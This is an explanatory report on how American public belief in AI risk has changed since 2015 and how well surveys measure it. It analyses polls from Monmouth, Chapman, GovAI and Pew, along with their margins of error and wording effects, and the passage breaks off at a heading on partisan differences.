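# How public belief in AI risk has shifted since 2015, and how well surveys measure it

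## What is public belief in AI risk, and how do surveys measure it?

Public belief in AI risk is what people outside the field think about the harm artificial intelligence (AI) may do, from lost jobs and false news to human extinction. Pollsters, universities and governments have used sample surveys to measure it since about 2015, mostly in the United States. They ask hundreds or thousands of people fixed questions and publish the share who chose each answer.

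The questions behind those shares measure at least five different things: whether people think a harm is likely, worry about it, rank it above other problems, judge AI's overall effect to be bad, or support a policy against it. Someone can hold any one of these views without the others, but news reports often treat all the shares as measures of fear.

### Five kinds of belief

Believing that a harm is likely is a forecast. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked adults whether AI will lead to more jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, fewer jobs, or not much difference. Seventy-one percent expected fewer. A retired person can give that answer without being worried about it.

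Pollsters measure worry by asking how strong it is. One question in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey report from the University of Pennsylvania, begins "How worried are you that you could lose your job" and also mentions shorter hours. In February and March 2026, 29% of adults were very or somewhat worried, 41% were not, and 30% were not working. The 29% is lower than Pew's 71% partly because Pew asked about jobs in the country as a whole, while Annenberg asked people about their own. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) found this gap between national and personal worry in survey after survey, in both Britain and the United States.

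Survey questions about extinction, meaning any that ask about AI ending the human race or threatening its survival, also measure either likelihood or worry. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The two polls covered different groups of people, and a potential threat is milder than extinction, so the 46-point gap does not come entirely from asking about worry instead of likelihood. These results do not show that fear nearly tripled over the summer.

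Ranking questions measure how important people think AI is compared with other issues. Gallup (2026) asks Americans every month, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" It offers no list, so AI is counted only if respondents think of it themselves. The Argument's pollsters asked voters for their top two issues, and 6% named AI. A quarter of the voters surveyed thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. They made up more than 90% of those who thought extinction was likely.

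Pew Research Center (2026) asked in February what "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on society over the next 20 years" would be. Forty percent expected a negative impact, 16% a positive one, and 31% equal parts of both, while 13% were not sure. This question measures general concern, a broadly negative or worried view of AI's effects with no particular harm named. Pew's best-known AI question, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, also measures general concern.

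Support for a policy is a preference about what governments should do. The Program for Public Consultation (2026), a research group at the University of Maryland, asked whether people favoured or opposed the US working with other countries to draw up "an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs". Nationally, 77% were in favour. Respondents give up nothing by saying yes, and they may want a treaty because they worry about AI or just because treaties sound sensible.

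These views also change separately. The Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated its survey in June and July 2026, and 1,241 people took part both times. In the four months between surveys, the share opposing new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 41.9% to 39.5%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

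### From answers to a percentage

Pew's June 2026 survey illustrates the steps. No public list of American adults exists, so Pew starts from the Postal Service's file of addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). This file is its sample frame, the list or method from which a pollster draws the people to survey. Pew writes to randomly chosen addresses and invites the adult with the next birthday to join a standing panel. For this survey it drew 4,069 panel members, of whom 3,488 answered. This is a probability sample, meaning that Pew selects people at random and each person has a known chance of selection.

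Few of the people Pew selects at random end up taking part. About 12% of those it approached replied to the recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited agreed to join, 40% of those who joined were still active by June, and 86% of the members in the June sample answered. Multiplied together, these rates give a overall response rate of about 3%. If the other 97% think differently about AI, random selection does not prevent the resulting bias.

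Pollsters try to correct this by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits. Suppose people without a degree make up 60% of adults but 40% of the sample. Each of their answers counts 1.5 times, and each graduate's counts 0.67 times. The published percentage is the total weight of the people who gave an answer, divided by the total weight of all respondents. Pew matches its sample on age, education, race, religion, party, past vote and frequency of internet use, among other things. Weighting can only correct for what the pollster has measured. If people who like technology are more willing to take online surveys, weighting corrects for that only as far as liking technology correlates with the measured traits.

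An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed themselves up to take online surveys. Pollsters select respondents from the pool and weight their answers, but nobody knows what chance any adult had of being in it. A PBS guide to reading polls cites Pew's warning that such samples may not resemble the wider population. Opt-in panels are quick and cheap to survey, and many published results on AI come from them.

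Random selection brings an error of its own, and for this one there is a formula. The margin of error is the range within which random sampling alone would move a result 19 times in 20. Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, call it "wiggle room". For a share p among n people:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the share in a random sample and the share in the whole population. 95% of possible samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the population share. The margin of error is largest when p is one half, and pollsters usually report that value. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) gives the calculation for 1,000 people: √(0.25 / 1,000) is about 0.016, and 1.96 times that is 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

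This assumes that every answer counts equally, which weighting undoes. A respondent with a weight of 3 stands in for three people but supplies only one person's opinion. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design inflate the variance of a result, and it goes under the root:

margin of error = 1.96 × √( design effect × p × (1 − p) / n )

With a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error for the same 1,000 people is 1.96 × √(0.375 / 1,000) = 0.038, or 3.8 points, which is what a simple random sample of 667 people would give. Annenberg's summer survey had 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67, so its margin is 3.5 points, compared with 2.7 points without the design effect.

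Subgroups in a poll have wider margins of error than the full sample. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) guide *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) gives the example of 200 Hispanic respondents in a poll of 1,000, whose answers have a margin of error of 6.9 points. A measured change between two polls includes the sampling error of both. Results from two samples of 1,000, each with a design effect of 1.5, must differ by about 5.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and many reported shifts in AI opinion are smaller.

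AAPOR also warns that the margin of error covers only sampling error, that nobody can quantify the error from a badly designed question, and that the margin does not apply to opt-in polls. Pollsters who use opt-in panels often report one anyway. CBS News (2026) gave a margin of plus or minus 2.7 points for a May poll of 2,064 adults by YouGov, which recruits through an opt-in panel. (The formula for a simple random sample gives 2.2.) Such a margin assumes that weighting has made the volunteers as representative as a random sample.

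### Why two percentages do not make a trend

In 2026, 39% of Americans told Gallup that AI does more harm than good (Gallup, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported 55% from a Quinnipiac poll in March, but Gallup asked about society in general and Quinnipiac about people's day-to-day lives. Gallup also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer. Quinnipiac appears to have offered no middle option, judging by the matching question on education in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

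The best way to measure a change in opinion is with a repeated question, one that a pollster asks in the same words at two or more dates so that the answers can be compared. On repeated questions, the share expecting harm from AI rose 8 points at Gallup and 11 at Quinnipiac. Comparing Gallup's 31% for 2025 with Quinnipiac's 55% for 2026 would suggest a jump of 24 points in a year. Even with a repeated question, researchers have to rule out three other explanations before attributing a shift to people changing their minds.

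Changes in the wording of a survey question are easy to miss. Until 2026, Pew told respondents that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do" before asking how much they had heard about it. It then dropped the definition and mentioned the change only in a footnote. Pew also worded its question on concern and excitement differently in 2021, the first year it was asked. Pollsters measure the effect of wording with a split-ballot experiment, in which random parts of one sample get different wordings. Even identically worded questions may not be comparable across surveys, because earlier questions can change the answers to later ones, which is called an order effect.

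A change in a survey's sample can also look like a change in opinion. Pew recruited its panel by telephone before 2018 and by post since then, and in 2024 it began interviewing some members by phone after years of running the panel entirely online. Differences between pollsters are larger. A house effect is a steady difference between pollsters' results caused by their methods rather than by opinion, and it is the reason not to combine two firms' results in one trend line.

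The remaining alternative explanation for a poll result is recent news. A salience event is a news event that suddenly makes AI risk prominent, and a poll conducted that week may measure people's views when they are most alarmed. Dreksler and colleagues give the calls to pause AI development as an example of news that may sway views in the immediate aftermath. People do answer differently in such a week, but the change may not last six months, and a pollster with only two readings cannot distinguish a temporary jump from a lasting trend.

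### What data exist

Researchers at Purdue University and three other American universities have collected survey questions about AI in a database, the AI Survey Hub for Attitudes and Research Exchange (AI SHARE). Its first release holds 1,872 questions from 218 studies, dated 2014 to 2023. Dreksler and colleagues used it in their review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, to examine how researchers survey people about AI.

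Surveys from 2022 and 2023 make up 52% of the collection. Of the 112 studies whose sampling method could be classified, 18% used a probability sample and 43% used an online sample with no quotas or adjustment. About 88% of the questions ask what people think and 4% ask what they feel, so few of them cover worry. Only 11% let respondents answer "don't know", so the results may count people with no opinion as having one.

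AI SHARE is a lopsided record because it includes only questions in English and 92% of its public opinion surveys are academic publications, while most repeated questions come from polling organisations. A second collection, Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, also lacks long series. It sorts similar questions, from a stock of 1,785 across 50 countries, into 37 groups. Thirty of the groups have two or three points in time, and the longest has six. The questions within a group are similar but not identical, so even these short series mix changes in wording with changes in opinion.

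In January 2025 the GovAI review stated that its authors knew of no longitudinal tracker of AI attitudes in the United States. That was too strong, since Pew had already asked its question on concern and excitement three times in the same words. By April Dreksler and colleagues had narrowed the claim to the lack of a "comprehensive, long-running tracker", which was fair. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) also calls comparable long-run data rare. The YouGov series it charts, on workers' worry about automation, starts in January 2021.

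Other series began even later. The readings in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) go back to late 2024, and Quinnipiac's repeated questions to April 2025. Lau and Nugroho (2026) write in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that no standardised global data exist yet; Gallup is putting its new questions to people in more than 140 countries this year. Germany and Britain have somewhat better early data, from a monthly German survey that ran from 2020 to 2024 and a British government tracker that ran from 2019 to 2022. US data from before 2021 are mostly single readings. One of the few exceptions is a question about thinking machines, jobs and the economy, which pollsters asked in April 2015 and again in January 2023.

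## What did people think before 2023, and had fear already grown?

The question about thinking machines and jobs comes from Monmouth University, which polled Americans by telephone about AI in spring 2015 and repeated nearly all the questions in January 2023. Between the two polls, the share of respondents worried that AI could threaten human existence rose from 44% to 55%, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good stayed at just over 40%. As far as polls of this size can show, fear of extinction had probably grown by the start of 2023, but general concern had not.

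### The Monmouth polls of 2015 and 2023

The first poll ran from 30 March to 2 April 2015 and reached 1,005 adults. The second ran from 26 to 30 January 2023 and reached 805. The pollsters used live interviewers and probability samples for both, and weighted the results by region, age, education, gender and race.

Interviewers first asked whether people had heard of AI, then defined it as machines carrying out "decision-making and thought processes similar to humans". Next, they asked whether, if "computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence", this would do society more good than harm, more harm than good, or equal amounts of both. Two questions followed on whether "machines with the ability to think for themselves" would help or hurt the economy and people's quality of life. The last opinion question was how worried people were that machines with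 AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race".

The table gives the repeated questions in the order in which interviewers asked them.

| Answer | April 2015 | January 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has heard of AI | 70% | 91% | +21 |
| Has heard a lot about recent developments | 12% | 35% | +23 |
| AI would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% | −1 |
| Thinking machines will hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% | +1 |
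| Thinking machines will hurt quality of life | 54% | 56% | +2 |
| Bad idea: armed drones that choose which buildings to attack | 54% | 63% | +9 |
| Bad idea: robotic nurses | 65% | 64% | −1 |
| Bad idea: self-driven delivery trucks | 67% | 62% | −5 |
| Bad idea: machines for risky jobs such as coal mining | 20% | 21% | +1 |
| Bad idea: machines overseeing nuclear plant safety | 60% | 58% | −2 |
| Very or somewhat worried about a threat to human existence | 44% | 55% | +11 |

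Most of the growth in worry was among people who were "very worried", who went from 16% to 25%. "Somewhat worried" went from 28% to 30%, "not too worried" was 28% both times, and "not at all worried" fell from 27% to 16%. Many people could have each moved up one step, with the middle answers gaining about as many people as they lost, so these totals don't show that anyone went straight from unconcerned to very worried.

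Cambridge Reports, a research firm, had already asked the harm question in 1987, and Monmouth University published the result beside its own. In 1987, 39% expected more harm than good, 29% equal amounts and 20% more good than harm. By 2023 the share expecting more good had fallen to 9% and the share expecting equal amounts had grown to 46%, so Monmouth described the public as more pessimistic than a generation earlier. That is a fair description of the balance between the two sides, but the share expecting more harm barely changed, from 39% in 1987 to 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023. The three 1987 figures also add up to only 88%, compared with 96% in 2015. The remaining respondents presumably had no opinion, and differences in how hard interviewers pressed for an answer may account for part of the change.

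People can also come to understand the same question differently over time. In 2015 the harm question was about something most people had never knowingly used. By January 2023, 60% had heard of ChatGPT or similar products, and just under half used voice recognition at least weekly, yet pollsters still asked them to imagine that scientists could build AI. Some may have answered about the chatbots they had read about, and others about a thinking machine that did not exist yet.

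### Is the 11-point rise larger than chance would produce?

Monmouth University's two published margins of error are not comparable, because only the 2023 margin is adjusted for the design effect. The 2015 margin, 3.1 points, is the margin for a simple random sample of 1,005 people. The 2023 margin is 5.7 points, while a simple random sample of 805 would have a margin of 3.45 points. The implied design effect is (5.7 / 3.45)², or about 2.7, so after weighting, the 805 interviews gave about the same precision as a simple random sample of roughly 300 people.

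The standard error of a change combines the standard errors of the two readings:

standard error of the change = √( SE₂₀₁₅² + SE₂₀₂₃² )

The standard error for 2023 is √(2.72 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 805), or 2.9 points, where 2.72 is the design effect, the factor by which weighting increases the variance. The pollsters did not publish a design effect for 2015. If weighting did not increase the variance that year, the 2015 standard error is √(0.44 × 0.56 / 1,005), or 1.6 points. The standard error of the change is then 3.3 points, and the rise is 3.3 standard errors. If the design effect was the same in 2015 as in 2023, the 2015 standard error is 2.6 points, the standard error of the change is 3.9 points, and the rise is 2.8 standard errors.

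Both results are well beyond the usual threshold of 1.96. If opinion had not changed, a gap this large would appear in about one in 1,200 pairs of polls under the first assumption and one in 220 under the second. The rise would fall short of the threshold only if the 2015 design effect were above 9, and polls like this one rarely have one close to that.

One objection is that the pollsters repeated nine opinion questions, and the largest of nine changes is more likely to look impressive by chance than a change chosen in advance. Multiplying the probabilities by nine corrects for this and leaves a chance of between 1% and 4% that sampling alone produced a change this big on any of the questions. The objection is a bigger problem for the drone result, because the 9-point increase in disapproval is between 2.4 and 2.8 standard errors and doesn't hold up after the same correction.

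So opinion among the kinds of people who answered the polls very likely moved, but how far is much less certain. On the more cautious assumption, the 95% range for the shift is about 3 to 19 points.

The flat results are also uncertain. The margin of error on the change in the harm question is about 7.5 points, so the surveys could have missed a true rise of 6 points. Still, worry about extinction rose 12 points relative to the share expecting net harm. That difference is at least 2.2 standard errors, so the two views probably diverged.

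### Could the polls have changed instead of opinion?

Three things about the polls themselves also changed between 2015 and 2023.

Part of the 11-point rise could come from a change in how people were reached. Landline interviews fell from 70% of the sample (703 of 1,005) to 35% (281 of 805). For this alone to produce the whole rise, people interviewed on mobile phones would have to be about 31 points more worried than landline respondents of the same age, education, race, gender and region. That is larger than the 26-point gap in 2015 between college graduates and people with no more than a high school education. A 10-point gap is more plausible, and would account for 3 or 4 points of the rise. The change could also have made the rise look smaller, since mobile samples tend to be younger and younger adults were the least worried in 2023.

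The sample frame also changed. In 2015 the sample came from random digit dialling. In 2023, 569 respondents came from random digit dialling, 152 from a commercial list and 84 from a panel of people who had answered earlier Monmouth polls. People who agree to a second poll may be more interested in public affairs than people who hang up, and the weighting didn't correct for that.

The change in the questionnaire is the most troubling of the three, because in 2023 Monmouth University added questions before the one on extinction. Respondents heard about ChatGPT, said whether AI would one day write whole news articles and whether that would be good or bad, and judged how likely students were to use such programs to cheat. After the questions on particular uses of AI, the interviewer asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and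 then asked the extinction question. Someone who has just thought about machine-written news, cheating and dangerous drugs may report more worry than someone who hasn't.

Some of the results fit this explanation well. Answers on harm, jobs and quality of life, which were asked about before the new questions, stayed flat, while concern about extinction, which was asked about afterward, rose. But robotic nurses, delivery trucks, mining machines and nuclear safety systems also came after the questions on ChatGPT and cheating, and none of them became noticeably less popular. If the new questions had made people more negative about AI in general, support for some of these uses should have fallen too. An order effect specific to extinction remains possible, particularly from the regulation question just before it. Monmouth did not run a split-ballot experiment, which would have measured this effect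 by leaving out the new questions for half the sample.

The 2015 figures suggest that greater awareness of AI did not cause the rise in worry about extinction. That year, such worry was about equally common among people who had heard a lot about AI (44%), a little (42%) and nothing (47%). If each group had kept its 2015 level of worry while the groups changed to their 2023 sizes, the total would have fallen slightly, to 43%. Greater dependence on technology does not explain the rise either, because the people who relied on technology most were the least worried in 2015, and their share of the public grew.

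On the other questions, the totals stayed flat when this calculation predicts that pessimism should have fallen. In 2015, 55% of people who had heard a lot about AI thought it would hurt jobs, compared with 78% of those who had heard nothing. If each group's views had stayed the same, the 2023 group sizes would have lowered the total from 72% to 67%, but it was 73%. For quality of life, the calculation gives 48%, but the result was 56%. Perhaps well-informed people became gloomier, or the newly informed never shared the optimism of those who followed AI early. These estimates are rough because only about 120 people in the 2015 sample had heard a lot about AI.

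### When did the rise happen?

The two polls were taken nearly eight years apart, so they are consistent with almost any path in between. Worry about AI could have risen steadily by 1.4 points a year. It could have stayed at 44% until late 2022, then jumped in the two months between ChatGPT's release and the second poll. It could also have peaked in 2019 and been falling by the second poll. Each path would suggest something different about what makes people worry about AI.

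Other pollsters asked about AI as a threat during the gap, but in different words. The fullest catalogue is *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), which the research project AI Impacts updated until January 2024. In 2017 Morning Consult found that 50% agreed AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. In 2018 the Brookings Institution found that 32% thought AI was a threat to humans and 24% thought it was not. In 2021 the Stevens TechPulse Report, a survey run with Morning Consult, found that 51% thought humans would likely be unable to control AI. These three questions were about different things, so the results don't show that fear fell and then recovered.

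The questions on jobs show how large such differences can be. In the same week of January 2023, 73% of respondents told Monmouth's interviewers that thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy, while YouGov found that 46% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, according to AI Impacts. A shift in opinion over a few days can't explain that 27-point gap.

A third poll asking the extinction question would help, but nobody appears to have published one. Monmouth will not run it, because its polling institute was due to close on 1 July 2025. The university's president announced the closure in *Important Update on the Monmouth University Polling Institute* (Leahy, 2025), saying that public polling no longer fitted the university's goals and had become harder and more expensive. Another pollster could use the same wording, but differences between pollsters' methods would make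 the results harder to compare.

The closest repeat of Monmouth's question came in July 2023, when the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours caution on AI, had YouGov ask 1,001 voters online how concerned they were about a "threat to the existence of the human race". Twenty-four percent were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned, for a total of 76%. That is higher than Monmouth's 55% in January, but the answer options differed. Monmouth also offered "not too worried", which 28% chose, while the July results have no answer between "somewhat" and "not at all". Including that 28% raises the January figure to 83%, so the July figure is compatible with no rise. YouGov (2025) later began its own series on AI "causing the end of the human race on earth", which is worded differently again. Gallup's question on harm and good closely resembles the 1987 one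 but leaves out the "if".

### The Chapman fear surveys

Chapman University in California has asked Americans about their fears nearly every year since 2014, including in the years between the Monmouth polls. *America’s Top Fears 2015* (2015) reports an April 2015 survey in which 1,541 adults rated 88 fears on a four-step scale from "not afraid" to "very afraid". Four of the items were about AI or robots. The share who were afraid or very afraid was 28.9% for robots replacing the workforce, 25.8% for trusting AI to do work, 23.9% for robots and 22.2% for artificial intelligence, compared with 33% for reptiles.

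That 22.2% is half of the 44% who told Monmouth's interviewers, at almost the same time, that they were worried about a threat to human existence. Someone can be "somewhat worried" about a remote catastrophe without being afraid of AI. Christopher Bader, a sociologist who worked on the survey, gave another reason for caution in Nextgov's *Americans Are More Afraid of Robots Than Death* (2015). He said that people rate a fear by both how horrible the thing would be and how likely it is to happen to them, and that their answers also partly follow the news. The article's headline compares 23.9% for robots with 21.9% for dying, a gap that sampling error could explain.

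A year later, the 2016 questionnaire replaced all four items with one, "Computers replacing people in the workforce", which 16.6% of respondents feared, according to Chapman University's *America's Top Fears 2016* (2016). The report still gave artificial intelligence and robots as examples of its technology questions, though neither appears in its full list of 79 fears. The new item ran until 2022, when 27.6% were afraid, and by 2024 the researchers had reworded it to name AI.

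| Fieldwork | Item | Afraid or very afraid |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Robots replacing workforce | 28.9% |
| April 2016 | Computers replacing people in the workforce | 16.6% |
| May 2017 | same | 25.3% |
| 2018 | same | 30.7% |
| July 2019 | same | 36.8% |
| January 2021 | same | 27.5% |
| 2022 | same | 27.6% |
| 2024 | AI replacing people in the workforce | 46.8% |
| 2025 | same | 49.2% |

The survey question switched from robots to computers between 2015 and 2016, but the new wording probably doesn't explain the whole 12-point drop. Fear of cyber-terrorism fell by 14 points and fear of corporate data tracking by 16 in the same year, so something was lowering reported fear of technology more broadly.

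The rebound in 2017 is also hard to interpret. According to Chapman University's *What are Americans really afraid of?* (2025), the research firm GfK collected the data until 2016 and another firm, SSRS, took over in 2017. The figures in Chapman's *America's Top Fears 2017* (2017) are unweighted. Fear of polluted drinking water rose that year from 27.9% to 50.4%. The researchers attributed this rise to the new Trump administration's environmental policies and to news of lead in the water of Flint, Michigan, but the change of firm and the lack of weighting may have contributed too.

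The years 2017 to 2022 are the usable part of the series because the question and the survey firm stayed the same. Fear of being replaced by computers rose by 11.5 points in two years and then lost most of that gain. Sheth (2019), in *America's Top Fears 2019*, noted that fears had risen in general. The tenth most common fear affected 35.5% of respondents in 2016 and 55.7% in 2019. Fear of being replaced by computers ranked 42nd of 80 fears in 2017, 48th of 95 in 2018 (Chapman University, *The Complete List of Fears, 2018*, 2018) and 40th of 88 in 2019. Since it stayed near the middle while nearly all fears rose, little of its rise was specific to computers.

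The later fall is harder to dismiss, because fear of being replaced by computers dropped 9 points between 2019 and January 2021, more than the sampling error of the two surveys, even though fear of unemployment rose by 4 or 5 points. In 2022, the last reading before ChatGPT's release could have affected the results, fear of being replaced was only 2 points higher than in 2017. On this evidence, fear of losing work to machines did not grow steadily before 2023.

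Then the figure jumped to 46.8% in Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024). The item now said "AI" instead of "computers", and chatbots had become common, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed to the 19-point rise. Fear of "technology I don't understand", which was worded the same in both years, was 21.7% in 2019 and 22.2% in 2024, so the jump was not part of a wider rise in fear of technology. Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025) gives 49.2% for the AI item in 2025 but omits the 2024 figure. The 2.4-point increase from the 2024 list is within sampling error.

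### Where AI ranked in 2018

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the most detailed American survey of the period for GovAI in 2018, with an online sample of 2,000 adults. To compare AI with other dangers, they showed each respondent five risks drawn at random from a list of fifteen and asked how likely each was to happen somewhere in the world within ten years. The AI risk was "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment", whether intended or not. Respondents then rated how large the damage would be.

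GovAI's *Appendix B* lists the full answers and the percentage the researchers assigned to each, such as 70% for "somewhat likely". The averages below are calculated from these and exclude people who answered "I don't know".

| Risk within ten years | Average estimated chance | Impact would be severe or catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Major natural disasters | 70% | 64% |
| Large-scale cyber attacks | 69% | 61% |
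| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 43% |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 53% |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 48% | 69% |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 44% | 37% |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 44% | 35% |

AI ranked last of the fifteen risks on likelihood, effectively tied with synthetic biology. It also had the smallest share of people expecting severe or catastrophic damage. But the share expecting catastrophic damage alone was not unusually low, at 15%, the same as for conflict between major countries. AI stood out for how many people expected minimal or minor damage (22%) or did not know (15%).

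The ranking is more informative than the percentages, because respondents gave high chances to everything on the list and were probably expressing unease more than making forecasts. Taken literally, the average estimate of 44% for AI would mean that Americans thought widespread harm from it within a decade was nearly as likely as not. Even the ranking reflects what was on people's minds more than actual danger, since infectious disease came fourth from the bottom less than two years before Covid-19.

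Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey also asked Americans how the effects of "high-level machine intelligence" would turn out, defining it as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human does today. According to AI Impacts' summary, 12% expected an extremely bad outcome, possibly including human extinction, another 22% expected a bad one on balance, and 26% expected a good or extremely good one. The median respondent put the chance of such machines by 2028 at 54%. The 12% is far below the 44% who had been worried about a threat to human existence in 2015, but expecting a disaster is a much stronger view than being somewhat worried about one.

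More people supported developing AI (41%) than opposed it (22%), and 28% were neutral. A 2017 postal survey by Gallup and Northeastern University had found the same mix of approval and pessimism, with 79% saying AI already had a positive effect on life and 73% saying it would destroy more jobs than it created. Most people were pessimistic about jobs well before chatbots, but most did not oppose AI.

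Two other repeated questions were first asked before 2023. In 2018 GovAI asked whether AI "requires careful management", and 83% agreed. In preliminary results from early 2023, 91% agreed, though AI Impacts cautions that these results may not be representative. Enthusiasts can agree with that statement as easily as people who are afraid, so the rise is weak evidence of fear. Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, has asked people since 2020 to choose between two statements, one on AI's potential to improve life and one on its risks, such as job losses and loss of privacy. In 2020 about 52% chose the potential and 33% the risks. By 2026, 43% chose the potential and 49% the risks. But the question was not asked a second time until early 2024, so this series cannot show whether the shift began before 2023 either.

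## Has general concern about AI grown since 2021?

In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and it was 52% again in June 2026. Although the overall share was unchanged, young adults and Democrats have become more concerned, while Republicans and people aged 50 to 64 have become less so. Repeated questions from other pollsters suggest that pessimism rose further between 2025 and 2026, but this rise barely appears in Pew's results.

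### Pew's series

Pew's question about the use of AI in daily life has three answer options. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives all six years of results. The dates and sample sizes below come from Pew's releases, except those for 2022, which come from Science & Enterprise, and those for 2023, which come from Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023).

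| Fieldwork | Adults surveyed | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

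Concern rose by 15 points, 14 of which came between the second and third surveys, less than eight months apart. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 99* (2022) gives a margin of error of 1.6 points for 2021, and Mahoning Matters reported the same margin for 2025. The margin on a change between two such surveys is 1.6 × √2, or 2.3 points, so the 14-point rise is about six times as large as chance would normally produce. The four readings since then are all within 2 points of each other. Concern may have drifted by a point or two in those three years, but there is no sign of a trend.

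Most of the newly concerned seem to have previously been equally concerned and excited. Between 2022 and 2023, that group shrank by 10 points and the excited group by 5. These are net changes, so they don't show how many people moved directly from excitement to concern.

Two polls together suggest that general concern rose some time between February and July 2023. Concern had hardly changed by Pew's second survey, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In Monmouth's poll at the end of January 2023, the share expecting more harm than good from AI was still the same as in 2015, although Monmouth asked a different question from Pew and its poll had a wide margin of error.

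Pew's question compares concern with excitement, so people can move into the "more concerned" group by becoming less excited, without becoming more worried. In 2021 Pew also asked that group for their main reason. Nineteen percent named job losses, 16% named surveillance, hacking or privacy, and 12% named a lack of human connection. Only 8% of the group, or about 3% of all adults, said that AI would get too powerful or outsmart people.

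### Could the change in wording explain the step?

In 2021, Pew's question began with a definition that gave "recognizing speech or pictures" as examples of what AI does, and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew then dropped the definition and asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that the answer options stayed the same and that Pew reports the results as one trend.

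The new wording can't explain the 14-point rise unless its effect was delayed by a year, because the rise came between two surveys that used the same words. Pew had already changed the wording by December 2022, when concern was only 1 point higher than the year before. The 2021 wording may still have kept concern down, since recognising speech is a harmless example and "computer programs" sounds more ordinary than "AI".

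The new wording could still have concealed a change in opinion between 2021 and 2022. If it added 5 points to concern, for example, then underlying concern must have fallen by 4 points that year to produce the result of 38%. The wording might also explain why the excited group fell from 18% to 15%, a drop larger than sampling error. Measuring the rise in concern from 2022 avoids this problem and gives 14 points instead of 15.

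### Young adults have caught up with their elders

McClain and Park also break the results down by age. The table gives the share of each group that was more concerned than excited.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
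| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group in 2023. Between 2023 and 2026, it rose another 13 points among adults under 30 but fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, who became the least concerned of the four groups. The share of adults under 30 who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026. News coverage has concentrated on the young, although the change among the middle-aged was nearly as large.

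These two changes almost cancel out. About a fifth of adults are under 30, so their 13-point rise added about 2.6 points to the national figure. Nearly a quarter are aged 50 to 64, and their 12-point fall subtracted about 2.8 points. The other two groups changed too little to affect the national figure much.

If the age mix of the 2026 sample roughly matched the population's, each age group's margin of error was between 3 and 5 points. Changes of 12 or 13 points are much larger than that, but the 3-point rise among people aged 30 to 49 could be due to chance.

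The age groups also contain different people each year, which may explain some of the change in concern but not all of it. About two in five of the under-30s in 2026 were still children in November 2021, and their generation may be more worried. But if everyone else in the group had kept the 2021 level of concern, more than 90% of the newcomers would have to be more concerned than excited to bring the total to 55%. Turnover explains even less of the fall among people aged 50 to 64, because fewer than one in five of them joined the group after August 2023. Even if none of those newcomers were concerned, the group's total would have dropped only to about 48%. Many people in both groups seem to have changed their minds, unless Pew was reaching different kinds of people by 2026.

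Answers to another of Pew's repeated questions support the finding about young adults. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that young adults have grown more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI in health and medicine will do for patients.

### Democrats are now more concerned than Republicans

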